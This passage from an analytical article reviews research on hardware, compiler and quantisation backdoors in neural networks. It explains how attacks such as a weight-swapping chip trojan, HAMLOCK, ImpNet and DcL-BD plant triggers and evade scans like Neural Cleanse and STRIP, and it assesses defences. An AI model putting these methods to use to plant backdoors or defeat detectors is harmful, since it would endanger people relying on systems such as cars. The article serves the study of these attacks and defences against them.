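Quantisation affected the number of changes only when p = 0. That version needs the fewest changes but allows each to be very large, and one large weight can stretch the range that the toolkit divides into steps. In the earlier example, weights lay between −0.51 and 0.51, the step size was 0.004 and a weight of 0.101 became the integer 25. If the attacker raises one weight to 1.53, the step size doubles to 0.008, the offset moves to −64, and the weight of 0.101 becomes −52. Nearly all the other integers in the layer change too, so the trojan would have to store the whole layer. With p = 1, the changes are small enough to leave the range unchanged, and the researchers chose this version for the chip.

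The table also shows that the number of changes needed depends heavily on the size of the trigger. With p = 1, a patch covering 1% of the image needs 617 changes, and one covering 6.25% needs seven. A larger patch can excite the network more strongly, but it is also easier to notice on a real sign.

Warnecke and colleagues conclude that sparse backdoors exist regardless of dataset and model size. Their best supporting case is a face recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its final layer, where five changes were enough, although they reduced accuracy by 0.80 percentage points. Other results fit the conclusion less well. For a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, AlexNet, an older image classifier, needed 654 changes with p = 1, compared with 80 for VGG-16. A backdoor with hundreds of changes is still sparse relative to the network, but it needs a larger trojan.

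### How well the attack worked on the chip

The researchers built the tampered accelerator on a Xilinx programmable chip and ran the traffic-sign model on it, using the German Traffic Sign dataset and a 50-by-50-pixel trigger. The seven changes that had achieved a 90% success rate in software were less effective after quantisation, so the researchers gradually raised the number to 100. The success rate levelled off at 83% after about 40 changes. They settled on 30, which gave a success rate of 78.15%. Clean accuracy stayed near 94%, compared with 94.49% for the quantised original.

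The researchers write in the abstract that the backdoor "reliably" manipulates recognition. The attack succeeded on 78.15% of stop signs with the trigger, so roughly one in five were not misclassified as right-of-way signs. That rate would still be very dangerous in a car, but it is well below the researchers' 90% target. The test used separate images from a dataset, with the trigger added digitally. A car's camera would record the same sign many times from different distances, and the results don't show how often the attack would succeed on such a sequence, or with a printed sticker in poor light.

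The same abstract, and BIFOLD's announcement of the work, give the 30 changed weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. This can't be a share of the whole network, because it implies a total of only about 43,500 parameters. That total is close to the 43,739 values that changed when quantisation altered almost the entire final layer, which has 44,032 weights connecting 1,024 neurons to 43 traffic-sign classes. The 30 weights are about 0.0002% of those in the convolutional layers alone, and a still smaller share of the complete network, so the change is much sparser than 0.069% suggests. It is also concentrated in one layer, mostly in weights that lead to the output for the attacker's chosen class.

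The added circuit is small because it stores little data. For simplicity, the trojan replaces whole 16-byte lines of memory, even if only one weight in a line has changed. Thirty changes therefore take up at most 480 bytes, whereas replacing the entire final layer would take about 44 kilobytes. The original accelerator used 37,379 lookup tables (small blocks of configurable logic), 6,440 memory elements and 90,309 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. The trojan increased the size of the circuit by 0.24%, or a few hundred elements at most. It added no clock cycles, so a user timing the chip would notice no delay.

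The evidence is weaker for the hidden interface that an attacker using a custom chip would need to load the replacement weights after manufacture. In BIFOLD's announcement, Rieck says that the team developed a way to configure the backdoor from outside the hardware. But the 2023 preprint of *Evil from Within* explains that the demonstration had no dedicated update mechanism, and that the researchers loaded the weights by updating the FPGA's bitstream. Someone who can replace a bitstream can already change the whole circuit. The experiment shows that a small circuit can substitute weights at full speed, but not how easily an attacker could hide a loading interface in a finished custom chip.

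### Why checks on the model find nothing

A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file, and a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved those bytes. Both checks pass because the file hasn't changed. They would also pass if the host repeated them on the copy in its own memory just before sending it to the accelerator, because the Trojan circuit replaces the weights only after they have crossed the data bus into the accelerator, where the host can't read them independently.

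Scans such as Neural Cleanse also miss the backdoor if they run on a trusted computer, because they read only the unchanged file. Warnecke and colleagues did not test these defences against their attack. They argue from its design that the defences must fail, and the argument is conclusive for scans of the file.

Input detectors that use the chip's own scores or activations might still notice the backdoor, because the chip runs a backdoored network once the trojan is active. In their 2023 preprint, the researchers concede that monitoring activations during use may be a solution, but object that the extra work would defeat the purpose of an accelerator. Some operators of safety-critical systems might accept that extra work. Even then, detectors could fail. STRIP, for example, could miss a trigger that doesn't survive blending, and the researchers optimised this one only for stop signs. Amgain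 and colleagues later tested several defences, but against a different attack that divides the backdoor between the model and the chip.

An accuracy test wouldn't help much, because the backdoor lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, far less than quantisation alone did. A customer who expected some loss from quantisation would have little reason to suspect the chip. The researchers suggest comparing the chip with a software run, which could reveal a discrepancy but not the trigger behind it.

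Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned three networks for 20 passes over 4,400 images to see whether retraining would disrupt the attack. The backdoor changes still had a high success rate on the updated networks. But the researchers chose a learning rate that preserved the networks' performance, so the test resembles a routine software update more than a determined attempt to remove a backdoor. The trojan they built activates only for the original model, though they suggest that a less strict version could accept any model whose weights match the original in their most significant bits.

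### What the attacker needs

The attacker model combines three kinds of access that few people have at once:

- the ability to change the accelerator's design before manufacture
- a copy of the trained model, taken from a device in use or obtained from an insider
- access to the target device, in person or remotely, to load the replacement weights

Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that these are significant capabilities, but say that nation-states and multinational corporations could have all three. They mention military and aerospace systems as likely targets. Different people could also carry out the stages without knowing the details of each other's work. In the paper's example, an attacker puts the dormant circuit into every car of a series but loads the backdoor only into selected ones, perhaps in a workshop or by breaking into a car at night.

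An attacker may not need to work for the chip maker to get the first kind of access. Xilinx publishes the design of this accelerator in encrypted form, but the encryption standard it follows has known weaknesses. The researchers conclude that an outsider could recover the design, alter it and encrypt it again.

The last kind is harder to assess. Someone who can break into a car and load data into its chip could also replace the model file, which would require no trojan. The hardware route has the advantage of surviving file checks, and investigators who examine the stored model would find it unchanged. This matters most if the target verifies software regularly. Otherwise, an ordinary backdoor would be easier. Loading the backdoor only into selected cars doesn't hide the circuit, because every chip in the series contains it and a laboratory could in principle find it by imaging any one of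 them.

### Shuffling the weights before loading

Warnecke and colleagues propose reordering the weights before loading them into the accelerator. This is possible because the order of the neurons within a hidden layer doesn't affect the result. Suppose a score is 2a₁ + 5a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons. If the host swaps the neurons, the accelerator computes 5a₂ + 2a₁, which is equal. A trojan set to replace the first weight with 9 would now overwrite the 5 instead of the 2, so the replacement would no longer have the effect the attacker calculated.

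The same applies to a full layer. Let A be the matrix of weights in the final layer, a the list of activations entering it, and P a matrix that reorders a list. Then

(A·P⁻¹)·(P·a) = A·a

so the final scores stay the same as long as the host also reorders the weights that produce a. If the host chooses the order of the 1,024 neurons at random, each replacement value has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the weight it was meant for. With 30 replacements, the expected number that land correctly is about 0.03.

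The order has to be secret and change regularly. If the weights were shuffled only once, an attacker who extracted the model from a device afterwards would calculate the backdoor for the shuffled version. The host would also have to shuffle the compiled weights, whose format the vendor's own tools couldn't read in this experiment. The vendor would probably have to supply the shuffling software, which would add to the trusted computing base.

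A more elaborate trojan could recognise weights by their values instead of their positions. This is difficult with 8-bit weights, which have only 256 possible values. In a layer of 44,032 weights, each value occurs 172 times on average, so a single value doesn't identify a weight. The trojan would have to compare longer patterns that the shuffle leaves intact, which would require more circuitry.

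Shuffling can stop the backdoor from working, but it doesn't detect the trojan. If the trojan identifies its target by memory address, it will overwrite the wrong weights, and 30 wrong values among 44,032 may cause too few errors for anyone to notice. If it checks the incoming data first, it may find no match and remain dormant. Either way, the trojan stays in the chip, and an attacker who learns the new order can load new values.

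The method also does little against trojans that don't replace weights. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes circuits in an FPGA accelerator that leave the quantised model and its weights unmodified but raise, lower or swap scores in the final layer, either periodically or permanently once a counter reaches a set value. Reordering the hidden neurons has no effect on these circuits because they act on the finished scores. Shuffling the classes as well would make it harder for an attacker to choose a particular wrong label, but the chip would still make errors.

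## Backdoors divided between the model and the chip

The circuits in *FINN-Tro* change the final scores after a set number of predictions, whatever the image shows. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify only stop signs with a certain patch must detect the patch, and a circuit that does this by comparing pixels grows with the size of the patch. HAMLOCK, short for Hardware-Model Logically Combined Attack, avoids the larger circuit by using the neural network to recognise the patch and the chip to change the answer.

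Amgain and colleagues alter at most three neurons to produce unusually high values when an image contains the trigger. The altered model still labels the image correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors these neurons. When they produce these high values, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

Let w' be the altered weights. An ordinary backdoor makes f(w', x') equal y_t, the attacker's label. With HAMLOCK, the function described by the weight file still gives the correct label, so f(w', x') = y, and only the chip's output, g(w', x'), equals y_t. The stop-sign attack had the same result but did not change the weight file.

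### How the neurons signal the trigger

A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. HAMLOCK's one-neuron version sets the weights for all pixels outside the trigger patch to zero, so the rest of the image can't affect the neuron. The attacker then matches the patch to the remaining weights, or the weights to the patch, so that the patch gives the highest possible total.

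In an invented example, a patch has four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and their weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The trigger pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 gives a weighted total of 5, while a uniform grey patch of 0.5 gives 1. Adding a bias of −4 changes these to 1 and −3, so the sign of the result shows whether the trigger is present. An ordinary image with a very similar pattern in the same place would also set off the backdoor, but this seems to be rare, because accuracy on clean images was the same with and without the altered chip.

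The models in the experiments used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The exponent gives the approximate size of a number as a power of two. The simplest circuit reads only the sign bit. Others compare the exponent with a threshold, which takes very little logic. 8-bit integers have no exponent, so on an accelerator that uses them, a threshold circuit would have to compare the integers themselves. Many of the low-power devices that Amgain and colleagues have in mind use such integers.

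A defender might inspect the neurons in the first layer, so the researchers also built a version with three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. Deeper neurons don't receive the pixels directly, so the researchers tuned them using 100 clean images and copies of those images with the trigger added. A single neuron doesn't always separate the triggered images from the clean ones, and the circuit acts only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds.

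The researchers first tried monitoring a model that had been backdoored in the ordinary way, with poisoned training data. No single neuron reliably distinguished triggered images from clean ones, and monitoring many neurons would have needed a much larger circuit. They also considered circuits that recognise the trigger without help from the model. An earlier design by Ye and colleagues compares 72 bits of the input with a stored pattern, and needs more logic for larger triggers. HAMLOCK's circuit reads between one and 24 bits, regardless of the trigger's size.

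The attack can enter a device in two ways. A customer might download an altered model from a public repository and send it to a dishonest manufacturer, which adds the circuits. This requires the person who uploaded the model and the manufacturer to cooperate. Or the customer might train a sound model, and the manufacturer might alter both the weights and the chip on its own.

On a chip built for one model, each neuron has a fixed place in the circuit, so the manufacturer knows where to put the trojan. On a general-purpose accelerator, the compiler assigns neurons to arithmetic units, so the attacker would also need to control the compiler to send the altered neurons to the units with the trojan. Amgain and colleagues expect this to take little effort because they assume that the attacker also controls the vendor's software.

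### Why a model scan has nothing to find

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that moves every image into one class. Even if it tried HAMLOCK's exact trigger, it would record a failure, because the model's label stays the same although the altered neuron responds strongly. The search can't find a link between the trigger and a wrong label in the model file because that link exists only in the circuit.

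MNTD compares a model's outputs on chosen queries with those of known clean and backdoored models. HAMLOCK's model produces almost exactly the same outputs as a clean one, even on images with the trigger. MNTD examines outputs, not weights, so this similarity explains its failure to detect the backdoor better than the small number of changed weights does. Amgain and colleagues attribute the failure to that small number, which they say creates no detectable anomaly.

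A more thorough search over images would also miss the backdoor, because no image triggers it in the model file alone. A scan of the weights could still reveal an unusual neuron, but the researchers did not test such a method.

### Results on four image datasets

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They used a small network called LeNet for MNIST, and both VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for the other three. The triggers were 3×3-pixel squares. Each result is an average of five runs.

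| Dataset | Largest loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Highest success rate without the altered chip | Success rate with the chip, one neuron | Success rate with the chip, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 1.0 | 0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.8 | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

Without the chip, the attack's success rate never exceeded 0.6%, which ordinary errors can explain. A clean CIFAR-10 model with 92.9% accuracy mislabels 7.1% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of images would be labelled as the attacker's class.

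The loss of clean accuracy is small but not always negligible. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by as much as 2.8 points, from 71.6% to 68.8%, with VGG-16 and three neurons. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 2.6 points, which doesn't match its table.) A customer who trained the model and knew its exact accuracy might notice such a drop, but could easily attribute it to quantisation.

The three-neuron version needs little data. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, tuning it with only five images gave a success rate of 70%, and 500 images gave 98%. It also worked more than 90% of the time when all the tuning images came from one class. Increasing the number of neurons in a deeper layer from one to nine raised the success rate from 74% to as much as 97.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.3%.

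Because a circuit makes the final decision, it can combine several conditions. In a small experiment, the researchers built a trojan that required two patches, one in each bottom corner of the image. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with either patch alone and 100% of the time with both. The paper also describes circuits that respond to a sequence of triggers or activate after a set time, but it gives measurements only for combinations of patches.

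### Which defences fail because of the chip

A defence that misses HAMLOCK might also miss an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. To check, the researchers repeated the tests with DFBA, an attack from *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) that puts the whole backdoor in the weights. Like HAMLOCK, DFBA begins with a neuron in the first layer that responds only to the trigger. It then alters one neuron in each middle layer to amplify the signal, and changes the last layer so that the signal raises the score of the attacker's class and lowers the rest.

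DFBA is a good comparison for HAMLOCK because both attacks recognise the trigger in nearly the same way, but HAMLOCK replaces the rest of DFBA's path through the model with a circuit on the chip. If a defence catches DFBA but misses HAMLOCK, the likely reason is that HAMLOCK moves that path out of the model.

The researchers also tested BBCaL, an input detector that Hu, Guan and colleagues introduced in *BBCaL* (2024). It adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Like STRIP, it doesn't need access to the model's internals. In its designers' own tests, its average area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.84 against a range of attacks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

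| Defence | Result on DFBA | Result on HAMLOCK | Did the HAMLOCK test include the altered chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detected 0% of models | Detected 0% of models | No |
| MNTD | Detected 0% of models | Detected 0% of models | No |
| STRIP | AUC 0.48–0.63 | AUC 0.45–0.60 | Tested with and without |
| BBCaL | AUC 0.40–0.50 | AUC 0.37–0.60 | Tested with and without |
| TED | AUC 0.89–0.99 | AUC 0.47–0.51 | No |
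| IBD-PSC | AUC 0.98–1.00 | AUC 0.47–0.50 | No |

Neural Cleanse and MNTD missed both attacks, so their results don't show that the chip made a difference. Cao and colleagues had already argued, with proofs under certain assumptions, that neither method can detect DFBA. Neural Cleanse probably fails because DFBA's first neuron outputs zero until the pixels are close to the exact trigger, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow towards it. A HAMLOCK neuron with a threshold at zero would cause the same problem, even if the model did misclassify the image. The argument that HAMLOCK gives Neural Cleanse nothing to find is still sound, but it rests on the attack's design, not on this test. A comparison with an ordinary poisoned model, which Neural Cleanse can often detect, would have been more informative.

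STRIP and BBCaL also did badly on both attacks. Their best result on DFBA, STRIP's AUC of 0.63 on ImageNet with ResNet-18, is too low to be useful. Both detectors assume that a trigger keeps working when the defender blends or disturbs the image. A neuron that responds only to a nearly exact pattern of nine pixels probably breaks this assumption, whether a circuit or the model's own weights then produce the wrong label.

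The tests of STRIP and BBCaL on the complete device are still useful, because there the triggered images do receive the wrong label. STRIP's AUC was between 0.45 and 0.52. BBCaL's varied more. It was 0.37 in one case, where BBCaL flagged 29% of triggered images and 49% of clean ones, and 0.60 in two others. These figures suggest the chip may leave some trace in the outputs, but not one BBCaL can use reliably.

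TED and IBD-PSC do perform differently on the two attacks. On DFBA, TED flagged between 81% and almost 100% of triggered images. IBD-PSC flagged all of them, with false alarms on at most about 10% of clean images. On HAMLOCK, both did no better than guessing. The paper's text gives 12.4% as the highest share of HAMLOCK's triggered images that either detector flagged, but its table lists 26.6% for IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10. IBD-PSC also flagged 27.5% of clean images in that test, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

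TED and IBD-PSC missed HAMLOCK but caught the same square trigger almost every time when an ordinary backdoor method planted it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports this result for detectors of both kinds, but it does not hold for STRIP or BBCaL.

Even the results for TED and IBD-PSC don't show whether these detectors would miss the attack on the finished device, because the researchers ran them on the altered model without the altered chip. Without the chip, the model gave the triggered images their correct labels, so there was no misclassification to detect. The results do show that the model alone passes both detectors, as it would if a repository used them to check uploads.

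TED might well catch it there, because HAMLOCK's second circuit changes only the final scores, which would then conflict with the activations. Amgain and colleagues did not run such a test because they consider access to the inside of a finished device impractical. It is practical on some devices, since some accelerators, like the one in the stop-sign experiment, pass each layer's results to the host. A dishonest manufacturer could falsify those values too, but would need a larger circuit to do it.

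### Retraining and pruning

Sanitisation has the same difficulty as scanning. Fine-tuning changes weights that contribute to errors, but HAMLOCK's neurons cause no errors in the model, so fine-tuning is not particularly likely to change them. The researchers even gave one defence, BEAGLE, a handful of images with the real trigger. The model already labelled these images correctly, so they served as ordinary training examples.

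The table in Amgain and colleagues' paper shows that the one-neuron versions of the attack kept a success rate of 100% in all these tests. With three neurons, the success rate after fine-tuning or pruning was between 89.5% and 100%, although they write that it was 100% throughout. The three-neuron success rate never rose after retraining or pruning in these tests. It either stayed the same or fell by up to seven points. The results therefore show that the attack resists retraining, but they do not support the paper's suggestion that retraining on triggered images reinforces the trigger.

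Pruning damaged the models more than the backdoor. One pruning method reduced ImageNet accuracy from at least 63% to between 52.4% and 59.0%, but the attack still worked at least 92.6% of the time. Plain fine-tuning reduced the three-neuron version's success rate the most, from 97.0% to 90.0% on ImageNet with ResNet-18, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. A defence called Democratic Training lowered the success rate to 90.1%, but also reduced clean accuracy by about five points.

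HAMLOCK gets past model-level defences without any adaptation to them, according to its abstract, but the researchers did adapt the one-neuron attack to fine-pruning. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would be among the first removed. The researchers therefore made a small change so that the neuron also produces some output on clean images.

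Also, if the manufacturer alters the weights after receiving the model, retraining or any other defence the customer applied beforehand won't remove the change.

### The size of the circuits

Amgain and colleagues described their circuits in a hardware design language and synthesised them for a 45-nanometre process. Synthesis software translates the description into logic gates and estimates their area and power. They did not manufacture a chip, so the success rates "with hardware" don't come from physical devices. FINN-Tro, by contrast, ran on a real FPGA board.

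The one-neuron trojan takes up 71.30 square micrometres and the three-neuron trojan 99.96. Neither adds more than 0.10% to the area of any of the three accelerators tested. The added share of power varies more between accelerators. The three-neuron trojan uses 0.0237 milliwatts, which is 0.01% of the ResNet-18 accelerator's power but 3.39% of the VGG-16 accelerator's, because the VGG-16 design is extremely compact and draws only 0.70 milliwatts in total.

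FINN-Tro's largest circuits increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.71% and the number of flip-flops by up to 7.49%. These are counts of FPGA components, so they can't be compared directly with the area of a custom chip. Because FINN-Tro acts on ordinary images, it also reduced overall accuracy by 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points. But its attacker needs no access to the model or its training data, while HAMLOCK's attacker needs the model's weights and a few clean images.

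The abstract calls HAMLOCK's trojan undetectable, but the researchers didn't test this with any hardware detection method. They argue that ordinary test inputs would almost never activate the trojan, and that normal variation between chips would hide its power use. Both arguments are plausible for a circuit this small, but its added area alone doesn't show how often an inspection would miss it.

The peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026. As of early October, no published defence appears to have been tested on HAMLOCK. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would need to check the manufactured silicon for trojans and monitor the model's internal behaviour during use. He also expects HAMLOCK's method of monitoring neurons to work on chips that run large language models, and says the team is developing attacks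 of this kind. All the published results concern image classifiers.

*Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) proposes a runtime hardware defence and tests its detector on all 255 combinations of eight triggers. However, the defence addresses backdoors that enter through poisoned training data. A customer would also have to trust whoever built it into the chip, and in HAMLOCK the manufacturer is the attacker.

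### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

Unlike the stop-sign attack, HAMLOCK changes the model's weights, so anyone with a trusted copy of the original could find the altered neurons by comparing the two files. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of a published one, comparing hashes is enough to reveal the change, though not where it is.

If someone has fine-tuned the model since, the defender has to look for a neuron that changed far more than the others, as with the Lazarus backdoor. In HAMLOCK's experiments, most of the altered weights either changed sign but kept their size or were set to zero. A scan for unusually large weights might miss these changes, but a weight that went from 0.3 to −0.3 would stand out in a comparison with the original.

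Whether the comparison is possible depends on how the attack entered. If a customer downloads a new model from its only source, there is no original to compare it with. A customer who trained the model has the original, but the altered copy is inside the finished device. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back out, partly because manufacturers usually encrypt FPGA bitstreams. The manufacturer could also return a clean file on request, and the customer could not easily tell whether the device was using it.

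### Other ways to divide a backdoor

In HAMLOCK, the model recognises the trigger and the chip produces the wrong answer. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reverses this division. Its attack, LATCH, puts a complete backdoor in the model, but the trigger is a pattern of internal values that appears only when an attacker disturbs the processor with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in voltage. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues demonstrated LATCH on a common microcontroller with MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

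LATCH uses a genuine chip and needs no sticker in the image, so inspecting the chip's design or checking images for a trigger would not reveal the attack. But the attacker must be close enough to disturb the device at the right moment, whereas a HAMLOCK attacker needs no access to the device after delivery. LATCH also leaves the path to the wrong label in the model's weights. Hommes and colleagues found that defenders could adapt existing detection methods to find this path, but only by making strong assumptions about which faults an attacker can cause.

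Amgain and colleagues leave GPUs out of their study, but a backdoor can depend on the GPU without any change to the GPU's circuit. Different types of GPU round numbers slightly differently, which normally does not affect the predicted label. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered neural networks so that a chosen input lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. They then adjusted the rounding differences so that the input received one label on some GPUs and another label on others. A defender who tested that input on one type of GPU could get the correct label, while a customer with another type got the attacker's label.

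## Compilers and design tools that change what the chip computes

Rounding differences also arise on a single chip, because compilers reorder a network's calculations to make it run faster. A malicious compiler can also add operations that are not in the model. In both cases, the chip may be genuine and the model file may pass every scan, but the program the chip runs contains a backdoor.

### From a model to a program or a circuit

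A compiler turns the network into a graph of operations and often fuses neighbouring ones to reduce memory reads. It then divides each operation among the processor's units and generates machine code. FINN, an open-source tool for FPGAs, produces a circuit instead. It describes each layer in C++, and the chip vendor's software turns these descriptions into logic and a bitstream.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of fusion. The compiler replaces

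((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1·x + 0.2

The two are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds after every step, so the last digits of the results may differ.

Let c(x) be the function that the compiled program computes on a correct chip. The strictest requirement is that c(x) and f(w, x) give the same scores for every input, and a weaker one is that they give the same label for every input. A customer can test only whether the labels match on a finite set of inputs, which is very unlikely to contain the trigger.

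The researchers compared the outputs of three networks on 100 inputs before and after compilation, using a CPU, a GPU and three common compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime). The scores didn't match exactly in any combination, but they differed by less than one millionth, and the labels always agreed. A scan of the model file therefore applies to the compiled program only if the two also agree on triggered inputs, and the scan doesn't test whether they do.

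### A backdoor added by the compiler

ImpNet, which applies Thompson's old argument about compilers, appears to be the first clear demonstration of this problem in neural networks. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM so that it adds a detector and a switch to the network's graph. When the detector finds a trigger in the input, the switch replaces the network's output with the attacker's. Neither uses the network's weights. The attack succeeded 100% of the time and did not reduce clean accuracy.

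The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In an image, it depends on which colour values in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels equal a reference value and which differ slightly from it. This gives 2^300 possible patterns, far too many to search. In a text, it depends on the spacing between repeated uses of a word such as "and". The example has seven spacings with nine possible values each, or about 4.8 million patterns, and the chosen one doesn't occur in Wikipedia. Ordinary test data would almost certainly not contain it. But the text trigger is much easier to find than the image trigger, because a defender who knew the scheme and could test 1,000 texts a second would get through all the patterns in about 80 minutes.

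ImpNet is visible in the compiler's source code, in the altered graph and, with difficulty, in the finished program, but not in the training data, the architecture or the weights. Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected language model and found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000 lines, within a program of tens of thousands. The names of three added functions were a clue, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove those names. They concluded that only someone who already knows the precise attack could find the backdoor this way.

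The paper also considers defences that act on the input. JPEG compression or random noise could destroy the image trigger, though an attacker could design one that survives them. A user could also run the model twice, once with added noise, and check whether the labels conflict. This doubles the computation, and the two runs must remain separate because a malicious compiler that processed them together could backdoor both.

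ImpNet could reach a user in a precompiled model, in a compiler program or online service, or in code that someone contributes to an open-source compiler. Auditing the source code helps only in the last case. Auditors must read the code line by line, because the added code contains no memory errors or similar faults that an automatic tool could find. The user must also trust that the compiler program was built from the audited source.

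Reproducible builds can provide evidence for that last step. A build is reproducible if the same source code and settings always produce the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build the compiler, or compile the model, independently and compare hashes. If one person's tool is infected, their file will differ. The comparison misses backdoors in the shared source code and backdoors that all the tools inherited from the same infected earlier tool. It can also raise false alarms, because some compilers time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, which may vary between uninfected machines.

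Translation validation compares a compiler's output with its input and tries to prove that both describe the same function. In principle it would catch ImpNet's switch, because a proof covers every input, including the trigger. The user no longer has to trust the compiler, but must trust the chip, the validator and the validator's formal description of the input and output languages. Existing tools do only part of this. Chen and colleagues discuss one for MLIR, a framework for building compilers. The tool supports a limited set of well-known transformations and mainly looks for logical errors.

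Ross Anderson, one of ImpNet's designers, concludes that users need to know the provenance of the whole chain, including the compiler (quoted in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*). Provenance, a reliable record of where each part came from, would help against ImpNet, but some backdoors work through a genuine compiler.

### Backdoors that a genuine compiler activates

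Chen, Peng and their colleagues built an attack called DcL-BD, in which the attacker publishes a model but doesn't alter the compiler. Before compilation, the trigger has no effect on the model's output. After compilation, it makes the model produce the output the attacker chose.

The attack depends on values extremely close to a threshold inside the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron outputs zero when its input is below 5. An image containing the trigger might produce an input of 4.9999998 in the original model and 5.0000002 in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to turn this difference into the wrong label. Clean images stay well below the threshold, so compilation hardly affects them.

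The researchers tested six image models with the same three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. Compilation raised the share of triggered images given the attacker's label from between 0.59% and 10.80% to between 96.64% and 100%. The rates before compilation were roughly what chance would produce. On clean images, the original and compiled models gave the same label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack also reached a 99% success rate on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

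Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean ones. This was correct, because the trigger had no effect before compilation. The tests did not cover the compiled models. Neural Cleanse would be hard to run on them because compiled programs usually can't calculate gradients. STRIP could run, but it blends images, which might move the values away from the threshold and disable the trigger.

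Testing with a different compiler can also make a backdoored model look safe. In one experiment, the backdoor worked 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU, but only about 10.8% of the time, which is chance level, in the other five settings. A customer therefore has to test the exact combination of compiler and hardware they will use.

Fine-tuning before compilation lowered the success rate from 100% to 24.43% and 18.39% on two networks with a chance level of about 10%, and from 99.99% to 4.78% on one with a chance level of about 1%. The effect was much larger than on HAMLOCK, probably because even small changes to the weights disturb such narrow margins.

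Reproducible builds don't help here, because every honest build activates the same backdoor. Translation validation can't require exact equality, because that would reject every compilation in the researchers' comparison. It has to tolerate small rounding differences, and DcL-BD needs differences no larger than these. The validator would also have to show that these differences never change a label, which is much harder to prove.

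The researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them. They searched for images whose two highest scores were so close that compilation changed the label. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values, provided that compilation still changed the label in at least 80% of cases. The remaining pixels formed the trigger, which was usually large. These results show that compilation can change labels in models that nobody attacked. They are weaker evidence of a security threat, because the search began with inputs nearly tied between two classes, whereas a planted trigger works on almost any image and produces the label the attacker chose.

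### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation changes weights far more than compilation changes scores, which gives an attacker more room to alter the model's behaviour. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) studies attacks in which the full-precision model labels triggered images correctly but the quantised model gives them the attacker's label. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 90.24% to 99.69% of the time after quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicates an earlier attack of this type, with a success rate above 90% at 8 bits.

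A customer who expects such an attack can try to disrupt it without knowing the trigger. EFRAP, an earlier defence, changes how the tool rounds weights, and another, LAC, corrects shifts in the activations. Yang and colleagues' own method, QVec, changes the weights beforehand. If Q(w) stands for the quantised weights, QVec calculates

δ = Q(w) − w

and then quantises w − αδ instead of w, where α sets the size of the correction. Take a step size of 0.004, a weight of 0.1015 and a tool that rounds to the nearest step. The weight is 25.375 steps, which rounds to 25, or 0.100, so δ is −0.0015. With α = 1, the corrected weight is 0.103, or 25.75 steps, which rounds to 26. If the step size stays the same, this correction reverses the rounding of every weight that was more than a quarter of a step from its nearest integer.

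The success rates below are for one attack, developed for language models but tested here on image classifiers. QVec's results use its setting that allows a 5% relative loss of accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Bits | No defence | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 97.99% | 0.34% | 0.54% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 96.60% | 2.32% | 1.58% | 10.03% |
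| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.31% | 0.50% | 0.53% | 0.14% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.34% | 5.42% | 5.39% | 9.30% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 97.95% | 4.21% | 3.59% | 0.74% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 98.15% | 38.62% | 36.74% | 12.86% |

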